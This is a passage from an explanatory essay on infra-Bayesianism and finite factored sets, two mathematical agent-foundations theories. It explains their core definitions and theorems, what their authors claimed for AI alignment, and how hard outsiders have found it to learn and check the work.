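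There are also ways to approach non-realizability without credal sets. Kosoy cites a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction on which AIXI rests. They showed that a version of it learns to predict a computable, deterministic part of a sequence even if the whole sequence is uncomputable. An idealised Bayesian can therefore learn that the even-numbered bits are zero after all, though the result covers only prediction and Solomonoff induction is itself uncomputable. Another approach accepts some permanent loss, proportional to the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. Kosoy argues that this approach can be restated in infra-Bayesian terms. She also says she does not see how to get infra-Bayesian physicalism from the alternatives, or the treatment of environments that predict the agent, as in Newcomb's problem.

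### What it means to learn a class of hypotheses

Regret normally measures how much reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Infra-Bayesian regret uses a less demanding benchmark, which is the highest worst-case value that any policy could achieve under a given hypothesis. The regret is the difference between that value and the worst-case value of the agent's policy under the same hypothesis.

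A class of hypotheses is learnable if a patient enough agent can bring its regret close to zero under each one without knowing which of them holds. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, measures patience by how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. Formally, the class is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every hypothesis goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

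Suppose that on every toss of a coin the agent can call the result, earning 1 if right and nothing if wrong, or pass and earn 0.4. Someone who knew only that the even-numbered tosses always land heads would call heads on those and pass on the rest, averaging 0.7. An agent that has learned this hypothesis will earn at least about 0.7 a toss in the long run whenever the even-numbered tosses really are heads, whatever produces the others. If the odd-numbered tosses are all tails, a fully informed agent could earn 1 a toss, but this agent is guaranteed that only if the hypothesis class includes another hypothesis that covers the odd-numbered tosses.

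The theory still assumes that the truth lies within the agent's hypotheses, but it only has to fall inside one of the sets. This is a far weaker requirement than a complete and correct description of the world. The theory's usefulness depends on the sets being small enough to give meaningful guarantees.

Kosoy and Appel proved that a familiar Bayesian result also holds for infra-Bayesianism. If a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, and the prior gives every hypothesis in it some weight, then any family of policies that is optimal for the prior learns the class. However, many classes are not learnable, and using partial hypotheses does not change this. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives a simple example with two possible environments. In one, action A leads permanently to a better reward and action B to a worse one, and in the other the effects are reversed. The agent gets only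 one try, so no policy can bring its regret to zero in both. Learning theorists call such irreversible mistakes traps, and they usually assume that there are none.

Learning can also be possible but too slow to be useful. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent enters the right password. A password of n bits takes about n bits to describe, but the time needed to find it roughly doubles with each extra bit. Showing how fast an agent learns requires a regret bound, a formula for how fast the loss shrinks. When Kosoy spoke to Filan in 2021, she and Appel had such bounds only for some toy settings.

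### What the authors claimed in 2020 and 2021

Kosoy and Appel introduced their theory as "a new, large, and unusually tractable vein of research", and they had already delivered some of what they promised. They had proved the correspondence between sets and concave functions and the consistency of the update rule. They also had the basic results on learning and analogues of much of elementary probability theory, including priors and Bayes' theorem. They had shown that their agents could do well in a broad range of problems where something in the environment predicts what the agent will do. Infra-Bayesian agents also play optimally in two-player zero-sum games, though Kosoy called this trivial, since such agents already plan as if they had an opponent.

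Two Bayesian agents usually can't each have an exact model of the other, because each would have to simulate an agent that is simulating it. Reflective oracles, an earlier proposal from MIRI, avoid this problem, but only if somebody has arranged for all the agents to use the same oracle. Kosoy conjectured that in games in general, infra-Bayesian agents would converge to rationalizable strategies, which are the ones a player could defend by some reasonable belief about what the other players will do. The agents would also be guaranteed a minimum payoff. She thought this could be proved, but she had not yet developed the area.

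She also expected the first paper to contain regret bounds for two standard settings: bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards, and Markov decision processes. The proofs were still in progress, and readers can check the later record to see how far they got.

Other claims about the theory were hopes. One can combine two credal sets by taking their intersection or the smallest convex set that contains both, and these operations behave somewhat like "and" and "or". Kosoy saw this as the beginning of a logic that would unite inductive and deductive reasoning and might be easier to compute with than classical logic. She told Filan that they had proved nothing about ease of computation. She also had a programme for applying the theory to embedded agency and to agents that reason about or improve themselves, and an idea for agents that learn mathematical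 facts by running programs. In the original announcement, she and Appel called the applications to embedded agency, reflection and multi-agent theory more speculative. The physicalism post of November 2021 was the first large step towards applying the theory to embedded agency.

A reader could therefore tell fairly easily which of the 2020 and 2021 claims were theorems and which were aspirations. But the theorems were mostly about the framework itself, and the results most directly relevant to AI alignment were aspirations.

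### From a theory of agents to safe AI

Nobody has claimed that infra-Bayesianism would make an AI system safe by itself. Kosoy complains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that people often confuse it with the wider programme, and that its relevance to alignment isn't clear without the context of that programme.

That programme begins with AIXI and tries to repair its faults. AIXI is uncomputable, relies on realizability, and has no guarantee of learning well in any particular environment. It values only what it directly observes, whereas a person may care how many people have malaria without ever seeing them. It also judges a theory's simplicity by how easily the theory predicts AIXI's own observations, as if physicists had to write their equations in terms of the colours on somebody's retina. Kosoy also wants a theory that can identify which systems in the world are agents and what their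 goals are.

Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that she wants such a theory because human values occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals. Blind trial and error can produce capable agents, as evolution did, but nothing comparable steers those agents towards human values. Building an AI that does no harm isn't enough either, since a program that does nothing would pass that test. She thinks that people will need aligned systems powerful enough to defend them against dangerous ones, and that such systems will have to work far outside their training conditions. Behaviour may change abruptly there, so experiments on today's systems can't show what will happen without a theory to extrapolate from.

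With a good enough theory, researchers could define what it means for an agent to be aligned, then design an algorithm and prove that it meets the definition. Where they couldn't prove this, they might rely on well-tested conjectures, as cryptographers do. Whether a system is safe would then depend on whether the model's assumptions hold for the real system. Kosoy grants that this would leave plenty of room for failure, just as a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

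For readers who ask why a particular subproblem matters, she has a broader argument that every fundamental question about agency is relevant to alignment. She reasons that if an AI lacks some aspect of intelligent agency that researchers don't understand, it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If it has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and the AI is probably misaligned.

This seems too strong. Engineers have often made things reliable without understanding every aspect of how they work, so the second half of the argument needs a reason to think alignment is different. Kosoy's reason is that the target is small, but that is one of the main points in dispute. Even if the argument succeeds, it supports work on all fundamental questions equally, so it gives a researcher no reason to choose non-realizability over another question.

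Kosoy described to Petillo several ways in which the theory might affect real systems. Researchers might develop a mathematical account of deep learning, the method behind current AI, and combine it with the theory of agents. They might also use the theory to invent a different kind of AI that they understand from the start. If neither worked, they could build simple algorithms with proofs of alignment and design practical systems by analogy with them. Deep Q-learning is a precedent, since it copies the form of a simpler algorithm that theorists do understand. The analogy route needs the least new mathematics but gives the weakest assurance, because the proof would apply to the simple algorithm while people would be relying on the practical one.

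All of these routes take time. In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so soon enough, since most of the work was still to be done. She told Petillo that she expected AI to take several decades to become a threat to human existence, whereas MIRI had by then turned to policy because its people thought too little time was left for the theory. If the threat arrives much sooner than she expected, the agenda loses much of its practical case, however good the mathematics is. She answered that a successful policy of delay would only give people more time, and that they would still need something to do with that time.

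## How do finite factored sets work, and what were they meant to deliver?

Finite factored sets need much less machinery than infra-Bayesianism. The basic theory contains only a finite set and ways of dividing it up, with no rewards, policies or learning. But Garrabrant came to it through a problem about agents. A chess player's move depends on the reply she expects, and the reply she gets depends on her move. If a causal graph treats the expected reply and the actual reply as one variable, its arrows form a loop, which such graphs don't allow. In MIRI's *Saving Time* (2021), a preamble to his posts on the theory, Garrabrant wrote that for several years much of his research had aimed to save the concept of time from such causal loops.

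He came to think that the loops arise when people confuse a thing with a simplified copy of it. The player's forecast is a simplified copy of what will happen, and she has it before she moves. He thought Pearl's method handled such copies poorly, so he looked for a different structure.

### Partitions and factorizations

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together make up the whole. One can think of it as a question, with the parts as the possible answers. Suppose a trial produces two bits, so that its possible outcomes are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three of the questions one can ask are:

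- X: what is the first bit? The parts are {00, 01} and {10, 11}.
- Y: what is the second bit? The parts are {00, 10} and {01, 11}.
- Z: do the bits differ? The parts are {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Computer scientists write this as Z = X xor Y, which is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ.

In Garrabrant's theory, a variable is a partition of the set of possible outcomes, and every partition counts as a variable. Four outcomes therefore give 15 variables. Garrabrant told Filan that this may be his deepest difference from Pearl, because he thinks nothing about a variable is real beyond the information it carries.

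A factorization is a set of partitions that act like coordinates. Each partition must have more than one part, and any choice of one part from each must have exactly one element in common. X and Y factorize the four outcomes, since each pair of answers picks out one outcome. X and Z do too. For example, if the first bit is 1 and the bits differ, the outcome must be 10. Y and Z form the only other non-trivial factorization. All three partitions together don't form one, because the bits can't both be 0 and also differ. The trivial factorization has a single factor, which puts each outcome in its own part.

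A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. Choosing a factorization means choosing which variables are basic. For example, if the set consists of the possible values of two bits, the factors could be X, the first bit, and Z, whether the two bits differ. The second bit is then derived from X and Z.

When probabilities are involved, Garrabrant thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness. This means the factors can't simply be the variables of a causal graph when one variable influences another. If Y is usually the opposite of X, for example, then X and Y are not independent and can't both be factors. X can be one factor, and the other is the extra randomness that determines whether Y is the opposite of X.

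### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If the factors are X and Z, the history of X contains only X, while the history of Y contains both X and Z.

There is always a smallest set of factors that fixes a variable, because if two sets, C and D, are each enough to fix it, so is their overlap. Every factor outside the overlap lies outside C or outside D, so changing it alone can't affect the variable. Changing all of these factors, one at a time, therefore leaves the variable the same.

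Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is no later than Y if every factor in X's history is also in Y's, and X is strictly before Y if Y's history contains at least one further factor. The four factorizations of the two-bit set give four different accounts of what came first:

| Factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | Y | X and Y | X and Y are orthogonal, and both are before Z |
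| X and Z | X | X and Z | Z | X and Z are orthogonal, and both are before Y |
| Y and Z | Y and Z | Y | Z | Y and Z are orthogonal, and both are before X |
| A single factor, D | D | D | D | No two are orthogonal, and none is strictly before another |

This notion of time orders variables by what goes into them, not by clock time. That fits Garrabrant's remark in *Saving Time* that his best short description of time is causality. Two orthogonal variables have no order unless one of them is constant.

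A coarse variable is never later than a finer one that determines it. Whatever fixes the exact temperature also fixes whether it is above freezing, so the yes-or-no answer can't be later than the exact figure. Garrabrant wanted this property for cases like the chess player's forecast.

Garrabrant also proved that one can define time without mentioning histories. X is no later than Y exactly when every variable orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. He thinks this way of understanding time would remain natural outside the theory of factored sets.

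### Orthogonality after learning something

Two variables can become related, or stop being related, once the value of a third is known. To handle this, Garrabrant keeps only the outcomes in which the third variable has a given value, and works out histories within that smaller set. A history must now meet a further condition. If one takes the values of its factors from one remaining outcome and the values of all the other factors from another, the combination must itself be a remaining outcome. Two variables are conditionally orthogonal if, for every value of the third, their histories share no factor.

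Suppose the factors are X and Y, and someone learns that the two bits match, leaving only 00 and 11. The history of X now has to include both factors, even though X alone fixes the first bit, because combining X from 00 with Y from 11 gives 01, which is no longer possible. The history of Y also has to include both, so X and Y are no longer orthogonal. The knob and igniter of the gas grill likewise stop being orthogonal once somebody notices that the flame is out.

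Learning the value of one variable can also make two others orthogonal. If A, B and C are independent bits, the pairs (A, B) and (A, C) are not orthogonal, because both include A. Once A is known, only B can vary in the first pair and only C in the second, so the pairs are orthogonal given A.

### The fundamental theorem

A probability distribution respects a factorization if it makes the factors independent. By the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, any two variables U and V are orthogonal given a third variable W exactly when they are conditionally independent given W in every distribution that respects the factorization. The theorem connects orthogonality, which is a fact about sets, to conditional independence, which people can look for in data.

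The proof turns probabilities into algebra. With X and Y as the factors, write x₀ and x₁ for the probabilities that X is 0 or 1, and y₀ and y₁ for those of Y, without choosing any numbers. The outcome 00 then has probability x₀y₀, and the probability of any event is the sum over its outcomes. For the whole set, the sum is

x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁ = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁).

Each outcome of two bits, X and Y, can be written as a product, such as x₀y₁ when X = 0 and Y = 1. The sum of all four products is (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁), which splits into a part for X and a part for Y because the bits can vary independently. For the event that the bits match, the sum is x₀y₀ + x₁y₁, which doesn't split this way because each bit then determines the other.

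Conditional independence means that, for all values u, v and w of the three variables,

P(w) × P(u, v, w) = P(u, w) × P(v, w).

If U and V are orthogonal given W, each of these four polynomials splits into a part for the factors in U's history and a part for the rest. The same four parts appear on both sides of the equation, so it holds whatever the numbers are.

The proof in the other direction uses the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into prime pieces in only one way. Suppose the equation holds in every distribution that respects the factorization. One can rescale any positive numbers into such a distribution, so the two sides agree for all positive numbers and must be the same polynomial. Now suppose that, for some w, the histories of U and V share a factor. Some prime piece of P(w) involves that factor, and this piece must divide the right-hand side. Because it is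 prime, it must divide P(u, w) or P(v, w). Garrabrant shows that it does so for every value of U or for every value of V. But then the factor makes no difference to that variable, so it can't be in that variable's history.

### Which bit came first?

Suppose someone repeats the two-bit trial many times and finds these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| X = 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

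X is 0 with probability 0.1. Z is 0 when the bits match, which also has probability 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. Both are 0 only when the outcome is 00, which has probability 0.01, or 0.1 × 0.1. The probabilities of the other three combinations of X and Z are also the products of their separate probabilities, so X and Z are independent. X and Y are not independent, because Y is 0 with probability 0.82, and independence would give 00 a probability of 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082 instead of 0.01.

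If X and Z are independent because of the underlying structure, their histories share no factor. Anyone who knows Y and Z can work out X, so every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or of Z. None is in Z's history, so they are all in Y's. By the same reasoning, Y's history also contains all of Z's. Since Z is not constant, its history has at least one factor, and X's history doesn't contain that factor. X is therefore strictly before Y.

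In one process that fits this conclusion, X takes its value first, and Y then takes the opposite value nine times in ten. Garrabrant also allows for hidden structure by letting the underlying set have more elements than the observer can tell apart, and the conclusion holds for every factored set that fits the assumed relations.

A causal graph over X and Y alone couldn't determine the order, because it would show only that the variables are dependent. X could influence Y, Y could influence X, or something else could influence both. Garrabrant's method infers more because it also considers Z. One can dispute the comparison with Pearl because it leaves Z out of the causal graph.

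The conclusion assumes that the independence of X and Z is structural rather than coincidental, as Pearl's method also does. A process in which Y comes first can produce the same table. For example, Y could be 0 with probability 0.82, and X could then be 0 with probability 1/82 if Y is 0 and 1/2 if Y is 1. X and Z are independent here only because of these particular probabilities. If 1/82 became 1/10, X and Z would both be 0 with probability 0.082, compared with about 0.030 if they were independent.

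The justification for the assumption is that a process whose numbers nobody has tuned will almost never produce such a coincidence exactly, though it may come close. If one instead changes the 1/2 to 0.6, X and Z are both 0 with probability 0.0100, whereas independence would require 0.0097. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take hundreds of thousands of trials. Garrabrant told Filan that this kind of inference makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat "an obnoxious number of times".

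Two fair coins, though an ordinary case, cause a worse problem. All four outcomes have probability 1/4, and any two of X, Y and Z are independent, but the method can't represent all three independences as structural. A variable orthogonal to each of two others is also orthogonal to the two taken together, whereas Y and Z together determine X. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to the theory, such as a rule that two factors are interchangeable, but he didn't know whether one could then still infer time from data.

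### What did Garrabrant expect from the theory?

Garrabrant listed many possible applications in his paper, and warned that some would very likely turn out to be dead ends. They varied a good deal in how far he had developed them by 2021:

| Claimed payoff | Status in 2021 | What he had |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring time without a given list of variables | Proved in two examples, otherwise sketched | Worked proofs, but no general method |
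| Handling variables that determine one another | Proved | A fundamental theorem that covers every variable on the set |
| Relating levels of abstraction | Partly proved, partly speculative | A proof that coarse variables are never later than finer ones, and a rough idea of what makes an abstraction good |
| Identifying natural concepts | Sketched | A new reading of the two-bit example |
| Describing what an embedded agent observes | Sketched | An exact definition and two test cases |
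| Explaining when counterfactuals make sense | Sketched | Exact definitions |
| Removing causal loops | Speculative | A proposed order of events |
| Describing continuous time and physics | Speculative | A conjecture and some counterexamples |

His other worked example of inferring time has three bits, and he proves that the first comes before the second and the second before the third. To show that the assumptions are consistent, he describes a hidden factor with three settings, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1, or make it copy the second. This gives 12 underlying possibilities, which produce the eight visible outcomes.

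No general method existed for drawing such conclusions from a list of independences and dependences. One could check every factored set up to some size, but Garrabrant didn't know how large a set to consider, so he couldn't say whether any algorithm could always settle the question, let alone quickly. The input is also not quite raw data, since someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different.

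The claim about variables that determine one another is better supported. The theory can express determinism in terms of orthogonality, because X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when Y determines X.

#### Finding good concepts

Garrabrant adapts an old puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, and its number and colour are independent. One could describe the symbol by its colour or by whether it is "grue", an invented word for a green 0 or a blue 1. To someone who knows the number, both descriptions give the same information, but colour seems the better concept.

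This is the two-bit example again, with number as X, colour as Z and grue as Y. If the number is independent of the colour but not of grueness, then by the same argument number and colour are primitive and grueness is derived. But if both numbers and both colours are equally likely, grueness is also independent of the number, so the data give no reason to treat colour rather than grueness as primitive.

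Garrabrant told Filan that his strongest case for the theory's relevance to AI safety concerned the concepts an AI system uses. A person overseeing the system would like to know what those concepts are, and describing a neural network by its individual units may be as misleading as describing colours with grue. He didn't expect to apply his mathematics directly to neural networks. Filan pointed out that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a system uses.

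#### Observations, counterfactuals and loops

In the usual picture, an agent receives observations from outside. Garrabrant wanted a definition of observation that also works for an agent inside the world. He proposed that an agent observes an event if the agent's choice is orthogonal to whether the event happens and, if the event doesn't happen, is also orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. Someone deciding whether to open an umbrella if it rains meets both conditions, because the decision can't affect the weather and makes no difference on a dry day, so they can choose as though it were raining.

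He tested the definition on two thought experiments about agents that face a very good predictor. In one, the predictor fills a transparent box with money only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller prize behind. The agent can see the box, but its choice affects what is inside, so by this definition it doesn't observe the contents. In the other, called counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent's choice doesn't affect the coin but does affect what happens on heads, so the agent doesn't observe tails in Garrabrant's sense. These examples help clarify the definition without showing that an agent using it would make good decisions.

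Counterfactuals have a natural meaning in a factored set, because one can change some factors and leave the rest alone. This gives a single answer for a variable whose value fixes every factor in its history. But if X and Z are the factors and the outcome is 00, Y could have been 1 in two ways, since changing X gives 11 and changing Z gives 01. The choice between them doesn't matter if the agent cares only about something that depends on these factors through Y alone. Garrabrant thought this might explain why some counterfactual questions seem clear while others don't.

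Garrabrant suggested that in the chess player's loop, the forecast comes before the decision, which comes before the full effects. Filan objected that forecasts can be wrong, so a forecast isn't strictly a coarse version of what happens. Garrabrant granted that the theorem about coarse variables doesn't cover a noisy forecast. His solution to the problem that had motivated the theory therefore remained a suggestion. He still thought exact relationships were useful in high-level models, where one might treat two calculators as giving the same answer even though either could break.

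Continuous time would need infinite sets, where even the definition of history can fail. Suppose the question is whether an infinite string of bits contains only finitely many ones. The bits from the millionth onwards are enough to settle it, and so are the bits from the billionth onwards. No bit belongs to every set that settles the question, so there is no smallest such set to serve as the history. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem would still hold for infinite sets with finitely many factors. He and his co-authors later restated and extended the theory as factored space models.

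#### How MIRI rated the work

MIRI described finite factored sets as "one of MIRI's largest results to date" in its June 2021 newsletter. Garrabrant had called the theory roughly as technically interesting as logical induction, MIRI's 2016 theory about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. In his talk, he presented a similar comparison as a matter of personal taste.

MIRI, Garrabrant's employer, gave no reasons for the ranking in its newsletter and cited no outside assessment. The paper collecting the full proofs came out three months later. "Largest result" is easiest to defend as a description of the fundamental theorem, but Garrabrant told Filan that he didn't plan to work with probability much in future. He wanted to use factored sets where he would otherwise draw causal graphs of agents, and for that he had definitions and hopes but few theorems. He also said that he sometimes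 thought research on embedded agency wouldn't be useful and that he should do something else. At other times, he found that thinking about more practical safety questions led him back to the same problems about time, counterfactuals and the boundary between an agent and its environment.

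## Who has been able to learn the mathematics and check it?

MIRI, which ranked finite factored sets highly, was Garrabrant's employer. Infra-Bayesianism had admirers besides its two authors, but some of them couldn't follow the work they praised. In LessWrong's annual review of older posts, one reader chose the infra-Bayesianism sequence as their favourite agent foundations work of 2020 and added that they didn't understand it. Readers have to understand a theorem before they can check it, and several people have tried to make the mathematics easier to learn.

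### Why the infra-Bayesian posts are hard to read

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, published a long guide to the sequence in January 2021. He thought Kosoy and Appel were good at giving an intuition for each idea. He blamed the difficulty on the complexity of the theory and on links to earlier research that the posts mentioned in passing or not at all. He advised readers who wanted every detail of his guide to set aside between two hours and a whole afternoon, and said they would then be ready to start on the posts. He also said he wasn't sure he understood all the results.

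Much of the hard mathematics is needed to handle infinity. An agent that may go on acting forever has infinitely many possible histories. Working with sets of probability distributions over infinitely many outcomes requires functional analysis, which extends the algebra of vectors to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. Shimi went back and forth between about twenty Wikipedia pages and still had trouble keeping up.

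He dealt with this by cutting the histories off at a fixed length. Each member (λμ, b) of an infradistribution then becomes a short list of numbers, with one for each outcome and a last one for b. A payoff becomes a list of the same length that ends in 1. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the payoff's value under that member.

The earlier example with the signal L fits this form. The first entry stands for the case where act A succeeds, and the second for the case where it doesn't. After L, P1 becomes (0.5, 0, 0) and P2 becomes (0, 0.5, 0.5).

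| | Under P1: (0.5, 0, 0) | Under P2: (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A: (1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act B: (0.6, 0.6, 1) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

These are the same values as before, and anyone who can multiply can check them. The general theory must also work for infinitely long lists. A set may then come ever closer to a worst case without containing one, for example, and the theory needs extra conditions to rule this out.

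Shimi also found a gap in the exposition. The post on decision theory works with sets of these lists but never states outright that the sets are infradistributions, the objects the previous post was written to define.

The theory also kept changing. Appel later still endorsed the sequence but thought much of it could now be explained better from scratch. One example was the "Nirvana trick", which gives the agent an enormous reward whenever a predictor wrongly predicts its action, so that Murphy never lets the predictor be wrong. In 2020 this had looked like an odd hack that happened to work, but it followed naturally from the newer mathematics. Appel also thought that the post on decision theory had aged much worse than the one on basic definitions. A reader who spent weeks on the 2020 version was therefore learning a form of the theory that its authors were already replacing.

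### Attempts to explain it

At least two readers first began to understand infra-Bayesianism through a conversation. Filan interviewed Kosoy for his podcast, AXRP, in 2021, and she gave plain reasons for things that the posts state formally. For example, she said that an agent can't have a perfect model of itself, partly because it might hear a prediction of its action and then do the opposite. Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of alignment research for the Alignment Newsletter, said the interview finally let him understand the sequence well enough to summarise it.

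Seven months after the posts came out, Shah's draft summary still needed correcting, although he was a professional summariser and both authors were answering his questions. He had presented the formal use of Knightian uncertainty in decisions as the theory's contribution, but Kosoy pointed out that others had done this before. After a long exchange about worst-case reasoning, Shah thought they agreed on the mathematics, but he was still confused about what it meant.

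A year later, Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, advertised for someone to explain the theory properly. Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, was a natural user of infra-Bayesianism. He considered it very promising because it offers guarantees about an agent's decisions, whereas logical induction offers them only about its predictions. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and returned to his notes more than once, but he still wasn't fluent enough to apply the ideas in his own research. He had talked to several people who had "bounced off" the existing write-ups and was tempted to conclude that nearly everyone did. The applicant would need to be a good editor and fully understand the mathematics, mainly topology, functional analysis, measure theory and convex analysis.

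The comments under the advertisement show how readers lost track of the ideas. One reader, who had given up after four posts, guessed that an inframeasure might be a Bayesian model of many Bayesian agents with incompatible priors. Someone gave a much better account in reply, explaining that an infradistribution is roughly a set of probability distributions with a good update rule, and that one can't simply update each distribution separately, for reasons they had forgotten. One of the theory's authors then supplied the reason, which is dynamic consistency, and λ and b are included to preserve it.

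A commenter with a background in mathematics had also tried to read the posts and given up. They couldn't tell whether the theory was worth the time without already knowing what it was about. They suggested that the pay for the job would matter, and another commenter thought this kind of explanatory work might cost $50,000 to $100,000. The search led to a hire, and according to a later comment, that person produced some work.

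Rogers (2022), in *Infrabayesianism*, also passed news of the vacancy to mathematicians outside alignment, on a forum for category theorists, who study mathematical structure in very general terms. The post described AI safety as a field with a few very advanced frameworks that only a small number of people can use. The nLab, a wiki popular with the same community, has an entry on infra-Bayesianism, last revised in May 2023. The entry explains in a few sentences what the theory is and where it comes from, which suggests that somebody noticed the theory but not that anybody checked it.

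Appel thought that exercises would teach the theory better than the posts did, and wrote a set that lets readers prove much of it. But the exercises varied unpredictably in difficulty. Fixing this required someone to work through all of them and report back, and few people did. For a while Appel sent the exercises privately to people who asked. By the end of 2022, the first part of the set was public, and Jack Parker had posted a series of videos for beginners.

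#### The bounty

The most pointed attempt, *$500 Bounty/Contest* (March 2023), raised the suspicion that infra-Bayesianism was ordinary game theory in needlessly abstract language. On this reading, an infra-Bayesian agent is a Bayesian agent that believes it is playing against an adversary called Murphy in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The reading also explains why the sets of environments are convex. If Murphy can choose either of two environments, he can also choose between them at random, so every mixture of the two is available.

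The organiser offered $500 for an explanation along these lines that covered the theory's main definitions and results, or for an account of where the comparison fails. Other readers added $980. One of them reported that Kosoy had said in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and that she had a result somewhere showing the equivalence. The organiser's own three-paragraph sketch counted as an entry, so nobody could win without adding to it.

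No entry did what the organiser had asked for, but David Matolcsi received 75 per cent of the pot, or $1,110, for an introduction that used no mathematics. The organiser called it the best conceptual explanation of infra-Bayesianism to date and said that it gave them a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does and roughly why. It contained no proofs and didn't connect its ideas to the formal definitions, so it can't have helped anyone check a proof. A longer mathematical explanation of about 12,000 words appeared in August, three months after the deadline.

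The result is weak evidence about how hard the translation is, because entrants had about five weeks and the prize, as the organiser acknowledged, was small for the work involved.

#### Gelb's introductions

Most of Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Kosoy and Appel now recommend, appeared in 2025. MIRI commissioned the work, and Gelb continued it at CORAL, Kosoy's research group. The series starts with the motivation and covers ordinary reinforcement learning before replacing single distributions with credal sets. It uses a simplified setting and puts the proofs in separate posts.

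One reader called the opening part, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, the best explanation they had seen. Another understood it well enough to attack one of its premises, that a learner can't cope with a world harder to compute than itself. In this reader's counterexample, an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points and lines. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another or the size of the largest group in which no two are joined. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell which rule applies by asking about a network of n points in which every pair is joined. The first rule gives n and the second gives 1.

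The reply was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived, because nobody could write down a usable class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. Whoever is right, the objection is precise and includes a worked example, which is good evidence that the explanation succeeded.

Gelb's series hasn't replaced the original sequence, however. Diffractor and Kosoy note that their posts contain some results not covered anywhere else, and anyone checking those results still has to learn the old notation.

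### How many people understand infra-Bayesianism?

People repeat the claim that only three people in the world fully understood the infra-Bayesian sequence. It comes from a mostly critical review of the theory that Matolcsi published in February 2023, at the end of a three-and-a-half-month fellowship at SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced researchers. He attributed the claim, in a parenthesis, to Kosoy, who was his mentor. A commenter asked who the third person was, after Kosoy and Appel.

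This is second-hand, and nobody recorded what Kosoy meant by "fully". She could count only the people she knew about, so she may have missed some who had mastered the posts on their own. The remark also concerns the original sequence as it stood by early 2023, before Gelb's introductions. It would be a mistake to cite it as the number of people who understand infra-Bayesianism today, or even just its main ideas. It is probably close as a rough estimate of how many people could then have vouched for every part of the sequence, because Kosoy knew who was asking her questions and had no obvious reason to understate the number.

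Matolcsi's account of his own experience is better evidence. He had trained in pure mathematics, spent three months reading and thinking about the theory, and could ask its main author questions. At the end he said he wasn't even close to understanding it in real detail. So a mathematical education was not enough for a detailed understanding, though he understood the theory well enough to write the explanation that won the bounty.

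Some readers hoped that a senior figure would assess the work for them. One asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, whether he had kept up with infra-Bayesianism and understood it well enough to have an opinion. The reader wrote that they would have preferred to judge Kosoy's claims themselves, but that very few people seemed able to, and that the theory had received little discussion as a result. Yudkowsky had often called other people's work unpromising, but the reader noted that this counted against infra-Bayesianism only if he had looked at it.

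Favourable opinions need the same caution. Demski's endorsement comes from a capable reader who got through three posts. Someone putting together a curriculum told Appel they were very excited about the agenda, and in the same comment asked for a polished write-up they could assign.

### Why finite factored sets are easier to teach

An outsider can check some of Garrabrant's claims by hand. For example, he says that a set of six elements has 61 factorizations. If there are two factors, one has two parts and the other has three, so the elements fill a grid with two rows and three columns. There are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways to fill the grid. Swapping the rows or reordering the columns doesn't change the factorization, so each one appears 2 × 6 = 12 times, which leaves 720 / 12 = 60 factorizations. The one factorization with a single factor brings the total to 61.

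Wache (2022) took advantage of this in *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, a guide that came out of a SERI MATS workshop on explaining mathematics. It uses small collections of coloured shapes, with frequent questions for the reader. In one exercise, eight shapes differ in colour, form and whether they are filled in. One needs to know a shape's colour and form to tell which part of partition A it belongs to, so these two make up A's history. For partition B, one needs the colour and the fill. The reader has to decide whether A and B are orthogonal. They aren't, because both histories include colour. A reader who gets this wrong finds out at once and can see why.

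The LessWrong team member who selected the guide for promotion said it led them to start picturing a factored set as a box with one dimension for each factor. They found the guide's pictures less helpful towards the end, where it turns to causal inference.

There is no comparable way to draw a set of infinitely many distributions over infinite histories. Readers of infra-Bayesianism also have to accept several new ideas before they see any result, whereas Garrabrant's theory needs only partitions and factorizations to define history and time. His paper is self-contained, with the definitions, the proofs and the speculation about uses all included.

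Some of the theory is still hard. Wache left out the definition of conditional orthogonality to keep things simple, although the fundamental theorem depends on it. Filan published worked examples of that definition, and Thomas Kehrenberg published toy examples of the theory.

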